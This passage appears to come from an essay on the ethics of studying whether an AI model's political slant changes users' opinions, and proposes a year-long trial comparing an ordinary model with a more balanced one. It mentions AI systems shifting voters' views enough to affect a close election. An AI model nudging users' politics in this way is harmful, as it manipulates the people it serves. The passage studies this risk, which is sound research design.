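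Large samples make the problem worse. An effect of one percentage point among 13,600 people would change about 136 people's minds, and a company that experimented on millions of voters could affect a close election. Researchers could avoid running the study in the weeks before an election and explain the slant to every participant afterwards, but the explanation may not undo the change.

A better option is to compare the model people already use with a more balanced version. Half of the volunteers would keep the ordinary model and half would get the balanced one. Nobody would receive more slant than usual, so the researchers could run the trial for a year or more, long enough to look for small effects that build up. Volunteers could consent to a trial of two versions and to regular surveys without learning which subjects differed. The researchers would still have to choose a baseline for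 "balanced" and defend it to people who disagree.
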